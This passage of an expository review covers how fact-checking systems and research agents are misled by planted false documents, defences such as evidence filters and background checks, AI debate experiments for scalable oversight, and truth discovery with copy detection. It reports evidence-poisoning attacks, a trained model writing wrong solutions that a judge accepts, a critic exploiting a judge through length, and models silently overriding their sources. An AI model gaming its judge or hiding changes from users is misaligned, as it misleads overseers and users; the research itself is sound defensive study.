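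When a source is false, support and truth require different behaviour. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models documents containing false or harmful claims. Models of higher overall quality reported the documents' content less faithfully, often overriding it without telling the user, and the study traces this to the training that makes models helpful and safe. A summary that silently corrects its source may be closer to the truth, but it fails a support check and would mislead a historian who wanted to know what the document claimed. A model could be both faithful and accurate by reporting the false claim and adding that it is wrong, but a simple support score could penalise the correction because the document doesn't support it.

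### Planted documents

In the Red Bull example, an accurate page led to a false answer. Other experiments test what happens when the documents are false. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) added machine-written documents to the evidence that fact-checking systems search. These documents presented claims from FEVER as true when their correct label was "refuted" or "not enough information". The genuine Wikipedia pages remained available in all but the last row of this table.

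| Evidence available | CorefBERT | KGAT | MLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 73.1% | 70.8% | 75.9% |
| Fabricated documents added, at most one fabricated sentence retrieved | 34.8% | 34.1% | 60.9% |
| Fabricated documents added, no limit | 28.6% | 29.0% | 51.9% |
| Fabricated documents only | 21.2% | 23.4% | 29.1% |

The three systems were among the best on FEVER at the time. For two of them, a single fabricated sentence caused most of the drop in accuracy, and many of the changed verdicts became "supported". Accuracy fell most on claims with no genuine evidence against them. CorefBERT's accuracy on these fell from 72 to 18 percent, compared with a fall from 74 to 40 percent on claims that Wikipedia refutes.

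Fabricated evidence might have lowered accuracy just by crowding out useful sentences. To test this, Du and colleagues replaced the fabricated sentences with random genuine ones, and performance fell by only about 7 percent, compared with about 30 percent with the fabrications. They also added 74 million loosely related documents from real news coverage, which lowered CorefBERT's accuracy by less than 3 points, much less than a few sentences written to support the claim did. But this comparison probably understates the danger of real misinformation, because few people publish falsehoods about the mundane facts in FEVER.

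The effect also appeared outside Wikipedia. For three systems that check scientific claims, scores for labelling the relevant abstracts fell from 51–58 to 26–41. On false claims about COVID-19, another system's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 69.4 percent, just above the 67.6 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

These experiments gave the attacker some advantages. The documents targeted the exact wording of each claim, and for about a fifth of the claims, they repeated that wording. For the FEVER tests, the researchers also assumed that the fabricated pages would have titles that the search could find.

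In the main test in *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) added at most two false sentences per claim to the evidence, leaving the genuine evidence in place. The accuracy of the fact-verification model KGAT on refuted claims fell from 71.2 to 38.4 percent. Rewording the claims after the false evidence was added made little difference. On a set of refuted claims, KGAT's accuracy was 40.5 percent with the original wording and 39.1 percent with the new wording.

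They also tested the opposite tactic of altering genuine evidence so that a system would overlook it. In the worst case, accuracy on supported claims fell from 89 to 26 percent, and about 90 percent of the changed verdicts became "not enough information". But when they left an untouched copy of the evidence in the collection, accuracy stayed above 88 percent in all three versions they tried. Keeping independent copies therefore protects well against hidden evidence but does little against planted evidence, because a system that finds a genuine page can still find a false one.

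Planted evidence was less effective against true claims. For the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, Abdelnabi and Fritz planted three sentences that credited Columbia Pictures instead. The system retrieved them alongside a genuine sentence naming Fox, but it still labelled the claim as supported, and its confidence fell only from 0.96 to 0.86. They suspect that the systems look for any passage that supports a claim and ignore those that contradict it, so the result may not show robustness. That behaviour would explain why false claims were so easy to support. It would also favour a dishonest prover, who needs only one supporting passage, over an honest critic with several contradicting ones.

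The three planted sentences also contradicted each other, dating the release to 2004, 2009 and 2012. Abdelnabi and Fritz propose using such contradictions to detect planted text. A system could extract further claims from a suspicious document, check those too, and see whether they are consistent with each other. They also recommend drawing evidence from several independent sources and recording who published it.

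### Research agents and a single false page

Those experiments used small models that predate chat assistants. An agent based on a modern language model can run new searches, read whole articles and compare them, so one might expect it to recognise an isolated falsehood. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether such agents do.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created four imaginary internets with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. Because the articles are about invented organisations and events, a model can't answer from memory, and the researchers know every correct answer. They asked 587 questions and, in half of the trials, placed one false article at the top of the search results. True facts typically appeared in several independent articles, while the false ones appeared only in the planted article.

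| Model | Correct answers with normal search | Correct answers with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The models could search and read almost without limit, but they didn't do more research when the sources conflicted. GPT-5 used its tools an average of 6.5 times per question without the false article and 6.6 times with it. People using the same search tool answered 98 percent of questions correctly under normal conditions and 93 percent with the false article. The sample was small and came from only one of the imaginary internets, but the result suggests that the available evidence was enough to find the right answers.

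All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers gave them only basic instructions. Newer models may be much better at comparing sources, but Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found a similar problem with models released in 2026. They tested agents that write long reports, built on two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, confirmed by hand that it was false, and made documents supporting it available to the agent's search.

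Without these documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7 percent did across the six combinations. Reports that only mentioned, quoted or rejected the conclusion didn't count as endorsing it. Adding more documents had little effect, and the share peaked at 61.0 percent with three.

Before the experiment, five models with access to search, including all three used in the agents, checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five classified as misleading. The agents therefore accepted conclusions from documents that their own models had recognised as misleading when they checked them separately. The selection also excluded any document that fooled at least one checker, and such documents might mislead the agents even more often.

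Reports were much more likely to adopt a false document's conclusion when the document arrived just before the agent wrote the report (85.5 percent) than when it was available before the research began or arrived partway through (40 to 44 percent). Research done after the document arrives apparently gives an agent some chance to find contrary evidence or drop the false claim. The document's position in the search results hardly mattered. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models trust whatever ranks first, but they tested only the top position, so their results can't separate the effect of rank from that of the false article itself.

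Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They couldn't change its search results, so they supplied the false documents as files and left its web search on. It adopted the false conclusion in 27 percent of reports when given one false document and in 54 percent when given three. A user who supplies a file may seem to vouch for it, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

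One defence was to have a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. With DeerFlow, this lowered the share of reports that adopted the false conclusion from 60–76 percent, depending on the model, to 20–58 percent. Telling the agent in advance to verify its sources also helped somewhat. For the weakest of the three models, combining the two defences worked slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

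### Filtering the evidence

Another approach is to remove planted documents before a system reads them, but researchers had done little work on this by 2025. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 published attacks in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* and found defences against fewer than a quarter of them. Thirteen of the attacks tampered with evidence, and only two of those had a published defence. One of these two attacks adds irrelevant search results and the other deletes parts of genuine evidence, so the survey lists no defence against planted falsehoods.

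Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested an attack and a filter. They used two datasets of real claims with evidence from web reports, RAWFC (three possible verdicts) and LIAR-RAW (six). For every training claim, they added five machine-written sentences that argued for a wrong verdict. These made up 3.1 percent of the evidence in RAWFC and 7.4 percent in LIAR-RAW. They then trained a classifier to predict verdicts from the 3, 5 or 10 sentences that a search ranked highest, using two search models.

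The false sentences lowered F1 in all twelve settings, by between 1 and 47 percent of its original value. The largest decrease on RAWFC was 15 percent. The 47 percent decrease was on LIAR-RAW, where the classifier was already weak and its F1 fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Each setting had only one training run, and results can vary considerably between runs.

The false sentences were only in the training evidence, and the researchers tested the classifier with evidence from the clean collection. The experiment therefore measures how much learning from contaminated evidence harms a system's judgement, not what happens when a working fact-checker retrieves a forged page. The training data paired true claims with sentences that opposed them and false claims with sentences that supported them. The classifier presumably learned to give evidence less weight, or even to interpret it the wrong way round,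 and then made mistakes with genuine evidence.

The filter, called GLAD, scores the top 20 sentences from a search and keeps the 10 that look least suspicious. Half of the score measures how similar a sentence's meaning is to that of the other 19. For the other half, the filter sorts the sentences into three groups by vocabulary and treats the largest group as genuine. Sentences far from that group, or in a small group of their own, look more suspicious.

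Qazi and colleagues evaluated it over five training runs per setting. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Dataset and search model | Clean evidence | Contaminated | Contaminated, with GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 |
| RAWFC, qwen | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 |
| LIAR-RAW, nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 |
| LIAR-RAW, qwen | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 |

On LIAR-RAW, contamination cut F1 roughly in half, and the filter recovered 73 to 80 percent of the loss. On RAWFC, the loss was about as large as the normal variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how much the filter helped. The filter did no measurable harm when the evidence was clean.

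GLAD removed 70 to 86 percent of the false sentences. It always discards half the sentences, so discarding at random would remove about 50 percent of the false ones. An older defence, RAGDefender, caught only 27 to 38 percent, which is worse than chance. Its designers had reported 94 percent against a different kind of attack, in which the planted text was less fluent. GLAD's result may not carry over to new attacks either, because a single model wrote all the false sentences, without any information about the filter.

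The filter also assumes that genuine evidence forms the main cluster. This is reasonable when a subject has plenty of good coverage and a few planted sentences, but the assumption fails if an attacker writes most of what exists on an obscure topic, or if many sites have copied the same error. When Glockner and colleagues searched for evidence on false claims, they found support more often than independent refutation. In such cases, the lone correction may be the outlier, and a filter like GLAD could remove it and leave the copies of the false claim.

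### When the false document does entail the claim

Better entailment models would prevent some of the errors in these experiments. A model that distinguished slogans from facts would reject the Red Bull answer, and one that detected disagreement would flag the two accounts of who released *Soul Food*. Current models also have room to improve. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that tests claims against a given document, *GauntletScore* (2026) reports 79.5 out of 100 for its own system, about the same as the best published system.

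If a fabricated page plainly asserts a claim, the page entails it, and a perfect entailment model would correctly answer "supported". Some of the systems Du and colleagues tested still gave the right verdict on 21 to 29 percent of claims with only fabricated evidence. Sometimes the fabricated text may have failed to support the claim. The researchers also think the underlying language models had learned some facts in training and used them to reject false claims despite the evidence. A model that followed the evidence more strictly would not have done this.

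A perfect entailment model is also of limited help when the search finds a genuine page along with the false one. It would report that page A supports the claim and page B refutes it, which is useful to know, but it would have no basis for choosing between them. That depends on how reliable the pages are. Suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, A is right about such matters with probability p, B is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. Then the odds that the claim is true are

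p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

If both pages are equally reliable, the odds that the claim is true are even. If page A, which supports the claim, is right 60 percent of the time and page B, which contradicts it, is right 90 percent of the time, the odds are 1 to 6, so the claim has a 14 percent chance of being true. An entailment check can determine which page supports the claim and which contradicts it, but not how reliable either page is.

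The number of pages on each side cannot replace these values. Six pages like A that supported the claim independently would raise its probability to 56 percent, despite B, but if five of them had copied the first, it should stay at 14 percent. An entailment model would give the same six verdicts in both cases. *GauntletScore* accounts for this by counting evidence with a shared origin only once, which requires tracing where each page got its information.

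## Debate experiments in which an opponent can quote the same text

When a prover picks its evidence from a text that the verifier can't read, an opponent with the same text can show the verifier what the prover left out. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debates of this kind as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The GopherCite paper also suggests an opposing agent as a remedy for one-sided quotation.

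Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with science-fiction stories:

1. The judge sees a question about a story and two possible answers, one of them correct. The story is about 28,000 characters long on average, and the judge can't read it.
2. Two debaters who can read it argue for opposite answers, which they receive at random. They write their opening statements without seeing each other's, and then take turns.
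3. Each turn has up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. Software highlights exact quotations in yellow, so the judge knows that those words are in the story.
4. After each round, the judge states how likely each answer is and can question the debaters. The judge decides when to stop and loses a few points for every extra round.

In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn, and the judge can ask questions, but nobody else can quote the story.

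Suppose the question is whether Captain Orlova knew that her cargo was dangerous. The debater arguing that she did quotes "Orlova had read the safety report twice." The software confirms that the quotation is in the story, and a support check would pass it. But the next sentence is "Or so she told the inquiry, while the report lay in her desk with its seal unbroken." The opponent quotes that sentence, which the software also confirms, and the judge now has good reason to think that Orlova hadn't read the report. A consultant, who has no opponent, could present only the first sentence. The judge might ask what comes next, but would have to think to ask, and the consultant could answer with a different quotation.

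### Results with human and AI debaters

Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of 154 human debates and 74 percent of 96 human consultancies, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. Debates were shorter than consultancies and revealed less of the story, 3.5 percent on average against 5.8 percent. The researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the mix of participants differed somewhat between the two conditions.

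Consultants quoted slightly more per round than the two debaters combined, but their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent who has read the story doesn't refute it, even if no quotation supports it. A consultant's claims can't gain credibility this way because there is no opponent.

When GPT-4 played the debaters and consultants, debate had no significant advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. It also used evidence poorly, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

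*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results from AI debaters than the earlier study did, using the same kind of stories. The main system, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were wrong in 12 percent of debates and 22 percent of consultancies, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were wrong 40 percent of the time. Picking the most persuasive version may not explain the difference from the earlier study, because judges were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy in a pilot that used GPT-4 without this step. The two studies also used different prompts and rules.

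Both teams examined the sessions in which human judges chose wrongly. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This contributed to 52 percent of the errors with human consultants and 74 percent with AI ones. Most errors in the AI debates followed poor performance by the debater with the correct answer, and 67 percent involved a poor choice of quotations. Often the debater didn't use a sentence in the story that would have settled the question. Human debaters with the correct answer failed to use important evidence in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, but there were only about 24 such debates.

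Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could show an AI judge. The judge did worse when the debaters could argue but not quote, because lying was easier. It did best when they could only quote, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one.

They used the choice among 16 arguments as a stand-in for training debaters to win. With an AI judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate on mathematics problems, where there is no text to quote. One copy of the model solves a problem, another argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model judges. Peak accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than without the critic, and it lasted, whereas the model trained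 without a critic learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. But an opponent can also learn to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to limit it to 150 words or fewer.

### How much depends on the comparison

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate because the consultant is wrong half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy and other methods on nine sets of questions, using AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. On the three sets with an article hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge did better after a debate than when answering without the article, and better still when they could read it. On the other sets, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate had little or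 no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

In another comparison, the AI system chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly for 88 percent of the questions with a hidden article, and on these questions judges were right more often with a lone consultant than with a debate. But when the system chose wrongly, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate.

The 2023 results with human debaters imply a similar trade-off. If half of the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88 percent of the time with honest consultants and 60 percent with dishonest ones. If a share h of consultants were honest, overall accuracy would be 0.60 + 0.28h, which reaches debate's 84 percent when h is about 0.86. This estimate is rough because judges who expected honesty would probably be easier to deceive. Still, an opponent helps more when the verifier has reason to distrust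 the prover.

### From stories to real claims

In the story experiments, the text is true by stipulation. If it says the seal was unbroken, it was, and no outside document can show otherwise. Both debaters also have the complete text. The theory of competing provers requires someone who wants the truth known and can prove it, and the debater with the right answer fills that role. A debater with the wrong answer can leave things out, misinterpret passages, or make assertions without quoting. The experiments therefore test selective evidence and unsupported assertions, but not fabricated documents or an unreliable collection of sources.

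Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that without verified quotations, a debater could invent an alternative story and the judge would have no way to discover it. On the web, someone can publish the alternative story first, and software will then confirm that quotations from it are exact.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The debaters, both GPT-4o, received web sources that included misinformation supporting the false version of each claim. Judges saw the arguments but not the sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Judges who started with the right answer and then heard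 a consultant argue for the wrong one ended up wrong about half the time.

The comparison with consultancy is somewhat biased towards debate, because the researchers chose the debate judges from people who had given thoughtful responses in the consultancies. This selection has less effect on the rise within the debate sessions. The experiment also lacked the yellow highlighting. GPT-4o had expanded short search snippets into longer texts for the debaters to cite, so even an accurate quotation from those texts might not appear on the original page. Since the judges couldn't open the sources, the results don't show whether a debate helps people recognise a false document.

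Debate can help people judge claims even when no documents are supplied. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) held debates on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic, so accuracy before the debates was only 41.3 percent. It rose to 57.6 percent afterwards, while consultancy made no significant difference.

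| Study | Debaters and consultants | Material they argued from | Human judges right after debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Hidden story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Hidden story | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Hidden story | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Web sources, some false | 70% | 60% |
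| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No supplied documents | 58% | 49% |

The questions and judges differ too much between rows to show how much harder real claims are than stories. But debate has an advantage of about ten points in four of the five rows.

AI judges benefit less consistently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. These results are more relevant than those in the table to an automated fact-checker that stages debates, because it needs an AI judge.

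In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a fact-checker and tested it on 500 *AVeriTeC* claims. Two debaters receive the same evidence, one supports the claim and the other attacks it, and a moderator gives the verdict. One false claim was that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. A single model accepted it because of authentic evidence that parliament had rejected an amendment to require such care. The debater attacking the claim pointed to the text of the Act in the same collection of evidence, which already imposed a duty of care, and explained that the amendment had failed because it was redundant.

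| Method, using GPT-4o for the verdict | Evidence from an automated search | Fact-checkers' own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 52.2% | 64.2% |
| Two models working together | 57.0% | 75.2% |
| Debate | 57.4% | 75.8% |

Debate clearly beat the single model, but two models that cooperated did almost as well, so much of the gain may come from going over the evidence again rather than from opposition. Without further training, a moderator based on a smaller model wrongly returned "conflicting evidence" much more often than the same model did without a debate. Training on recorded debates largely fixed this.

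### What a short quotation can't settle

A single sentence in the story can refute the claim that Orlova never opened the report. If the claim is true, there may be no sentence that says so, and the honest debater can only point out that the opponent hasn't quoted one that refutes it. That is good evidence when the opponent has the whole story and a strong motive to search it. Michael and colleagues discuss a cautious alternative in which the judge accepts only positive proof, but this makes debate somewhat less powerful because the absence of a refutation would no longer count as evidence.

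Statistical claims are harder to settle with quotations. Suppose that Orlova tells the truth in 40 scenes and lies in 10, and the question is whether she is usually honest. If each side can quote one scene per round, then after five rounds the judge has seen five truths and five lies, all quoted accurately. The lies would run out only after ten rounds. A certified count of all 50 scenes would settle the question at once. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics. In their experiment, 26 percent of the errors in debates involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations. Expertise gained from many examples may be even harder to convey with them.

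Long chains of reasoning cause a related problem. In debates about physics puzzles in 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that neither side could say where the mistake was, although both knew there was one. This was not a significant problem in the story debates, where a debater could usually answer with a passage from the text.

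The rules also affect whether counter-evidence reaches the judge. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates about crime stories in which each side accuses a different suspect. Both sides draw on the same pool of facts and may not invent any. Each side first presents facts that favour its case, then argues and rebuts. A rebuttal may not introduce new evidence, so a debater who had not already quoted the sentence about the unbroken seal could not quote it then.

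Above all, the honest side has to find the counter-evidence. An opponent's silence, like a search that finds nothing, is weak evidence that no contradicting passage exists unless the opponent would probably have found one. Debaters often missed the best passage even in a story they could read in full, and they would probably miss more if they had to search the web.

In He and colleagues' system, both debaters receive the same retrieved evidence and can't look for more, so neither can produce a document that the search missed. Replacing that evidence with the fact-checkers' own raised the accuracy of debate by 18 points, whereas adding debate to the automated search raised accuracy by only 5. *Tool-MAD* (2026) lets the agents search for themselves, one in a fixed collection and the other on the live web. They revise their answers after reading each other's, and if they still disagree, a judge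 decides. Searching separately makes the agents more likely to find a missing document, but also more likely to bring in a false one.

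## Experiments on judging the source itself

Entailment models and debates over quotations cannot determine how reliable a page is. To judge reliability, a system can look up a published rating of the site, write a background check on the publisher, or score each source by comparing its claims with those of other sources. Some researchers instead limit how much any one document can influence the answer.

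### Ratings and background checks

The option that takes the least work is to look up an existing rating of the source. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, publishes reports on almost 7,000 media organisations and rates their bias and factual reporting. In *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection*, Bukke, Pandey and colleagues (2025) convert the website's credibility categories into weights, from about 1 for high credibility to about 0 for low. Unrated sites get about 0.5 so that the system doesn't unfairly exclude less popular ones. A page's total score is a weighted average of this credibility value, two measures of how closely the page matches the claim, and a score for the page's date.

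Averaging lets a close match make up for a doubtful source. Suppose all four parts of the score count equally. A fabricated page on a new website repeats the claim almost word for word and has a suitable date. It scores 1 on both measures of the match, 1 for the date and 0.5 for the source because the site is unrated, an average of 0.875. A report in a top-rated newspaper uses different words, so it scores 0.6 and 0.7 for the match and 1 for the other two parts. Its average is 0.825, so the fabricated page ranks higher. Other weights could reverse the order, but an attacker can always escape a bad rating by starting a new site.

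A written background check gives reasons for trusting or distrusting a source, which a single number omits. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, defines it as a summary of facts that could change how much some reader trusts a source relative to others. These include who owns and funds the publisher, its known biases, and which of its stories have failed fact-checks. The paper's dataset contains 6,709 reports from Media Bias/Fact Check with the ratings removed.

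To write a check, a language model first lists information about the publisher from its training data. The system then runs seven searches on topics such as funding and ownership, extracts short answers from the results, and has the model add them to the list. With GPT-3.5, the checks contained 22.7 percent of the facts in the human-written reports before the searches and 26.1 percent afterwards. They contradicted the reports on about 6 percent of the facts. The automated scoring was noisy and gave the human-written reports only 84 percent when comparing them with themselves, so the true coverage was probably somewhat higher.

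Newer models haven't improved much on this. *MEDIAREF* provides a fixed collection of 21,921 web documents about 200 news outlets. Eight models used it to write background checks and recovered between 25 and 30 percent of the facts. The collection includes pages that the human-written reports cite, so poor web search can't fully explain the low recovery.

The checks were weakest for local newspapers. Two of the researchers rated how informative each check was from 0 to 3, and 71 percent of the checks on local outlets scored 1 or less. One model wrote that there was no public record of *The Jackson Sun* failing a fact-check. That could mean that the newspaper is careful or that no fact-checker has examined it. A search that finds no refutation is ambiguous in the same way.

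Even imperfect checks seem to help people. Schlichtkrull asked 11 language technology researchers to consider questions, each with two conflicting documents from the first page of Google's results. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), they rated deciding which source to trust at 1.95 with a background check and 2.88 without. When they compared answers GPT-4 wrote from a single document, they preferred the answer written with a background check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the one without in 26. But the experiment measured preferences and how misleading the answers seemed, not whether the answers were correct.

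Media Bias/Fact Check had reports on 29 of the 40 sources in the same experiment, but 9 of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information. So half of the sources that a searcher would easily have come across had no adequate report.

### Scoring sources by their claims

Truth discovery doesn't need anyone to have rated a source. It gives a source a high score if its claims are probably true, and considers a claim probably true if high-scoring sources make it. The definition is circular, so the algorithm starts with a guess and improves it. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, describe a version for questions that have one right answer and n possible wrong ones. Leaving copying aside for the moment, it has five steps:

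1. Give every source the same accuracy, such as 0.8.
2. For each answer to a question, multiply together the factors nA/(1 − A) of all the sources that give it, where A is a source's accuracy. An answer that nobody gives has a weight of 1.
3. Divide each answer's weight by the total for all possible answers to get its probability.
4. Set each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers.
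5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the accuracies no longer change.

In one example, three sources name different employers for a researcher called Carey. Their accuracies are 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, and there are five possible wrong answers. This gives their answers weights of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3, while the three employers that no source named have a weight of 1 each. The most accurate source's answer therefore has a probability of 162/175.5, or 92 percent. A simple vote would have produced a three-way tie.

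The calculation assumes that sources make their mistakes independently, that all wrong answers are equally likely, and that a source gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If most sources share a popular misconception, the last two assumptions fail, and the algorithm gives higher scores to the sources that repeat it.

### Agreement and copying

Agreement among sources is much stronger evidence when the sources are independent. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and sources are right about such claims 80 percent of the time. Each independent source that supports the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three of them make the odds 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5 percent. If two of the three copied the third, they add no evidence, and the probability is 80 percent.

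A verifier who initially thinks independence and copying equally likely should be 86 percent sure of the claim when all three sources agree on it. This is below the midpoint of 98.5 percent (for independent sources) and 80 percent (for copies) because agreement is some evidence of copying as well as of truth. Three copies always agree, while three independent sources agree only 52 percent of the time.

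In truth discovery, undetected copying also distorts the sources' scores. Dong and colleagues give an example with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Source C makes three mistakes, D copies C, and E copies C and adds a mistake. The last column shows the scores after one round of the five steps above, with n = 5.

| Source | Stonebraker | DeWitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy | Right answers | Score |
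|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google | 5 | 0.42 |
| B | Berkeley | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | AT&T | Google | 3 | 0.22 |
| C | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington | 2 | 0.98 |
| D (copies C) | MIT | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington | 2 | 0.98 |
| E (copies C) | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | BEA | Washington | 1 | 0.78 |

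Source A has every answer right but scores less than half as much as C, which has two right. C's false answers get three votes each, so they look true, which raises the scores of the sources that gave them. In the next round, C's factor is about 230 and A's is below 4, so the errors become even harder to correct.

The remedy is to look for shared mistakes, which are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. Suppose two sources are each right 80 percent of the time, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its answers. If one source copies the other, they are 1.2 times as likely to give the same right answer as they would be if they were independent, but 40 times as likely to give the same wrong answer. The full algorithm uses such ratios to estimate the probability of copying for every pair of sources, then gives less weight to answers that a source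 probably copied.

Copy detection has to start in the first round, because once copied errors have been voted true, sharing them no longer looks suspicious. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three sources name New York City as the capital of New York State, three name Albany and three name Buffalo. After one round, New York City has a 0.84 probability of being correct and Albany only 0.07. But the three sources that name New York City also share other answers, including a wrong capital for New Jersey, and the algorithm increasingly discounts them as copies. By the fifth round, New York City has fallen to 0.02 and Albany has risen to 0.94.

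Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the method's answers against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Books with the right author list |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Detecting copying | 83% |
| Both | 87% |

Detecting copying between bookstores helped more than weighting them by accuracy. The bookstores that others copied most were not especially reliable. A vote among the ten most copied found the right authors for only 58 percent of the books.

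Applying this to fact-checking is harder. Bookstores fill in the same fields for the same books, whereas two news sites may have few comparable claims. Many claims are also either true or false, which leaves only one possible wrong answer. In the earlier calculation, that would make a shared mistake about 4 times as likely under copying, instead of 40 times, so the algorithm would need many more shared mistakes to detect copying. Sources can also depend on each other without copying each other directly. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes several sources copying a common one, copying through intermediaries, and more general correlations. In all these cases, agreement should raise the verifier's confidence less than it would if the sources were independent.

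### A medical belief that spread through citations

Copying in science can be harder to see, because researchers restate earlier results in their own words and cite them properly. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The belief is that patients' muscle fibres produce and are damaged by β-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this belief and mapped the 675 citations between them.

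Four heavily cited papers, all from the same laboratory, reported experimental data supporting the belief, though two of them probably presented mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 of the 35 patients examined. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to all ten papers. Loyalty to one laboratory doesn't fully explain this, since two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones.

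Reviews then multiplied the effect. Papers form a chain of citations when one cites a second and the second cites a third. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains that supported the belief, and four review articles by one research group, none with new data on the question, were part of 95 percent of them. At least 200 articles stated the belief, but the four main studies behind it came from one laboratory.

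A support check would have caught some of the problems. Three papers cited a study as confirmation although it had found neither β-amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Elsewhere, a paper presented its source's hypothesis as fact. But a support check would pass a paper that accurately cited one of the four supportive studies and ignored the other six studies.

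Greenberg showed that the belief's authority came largely from what researchers chose to cite, but did not set out to prove the belief false. In a simulation, Greenberg changed the supportive statements so that they also acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities in the network too.

### Warnings supplied to the model

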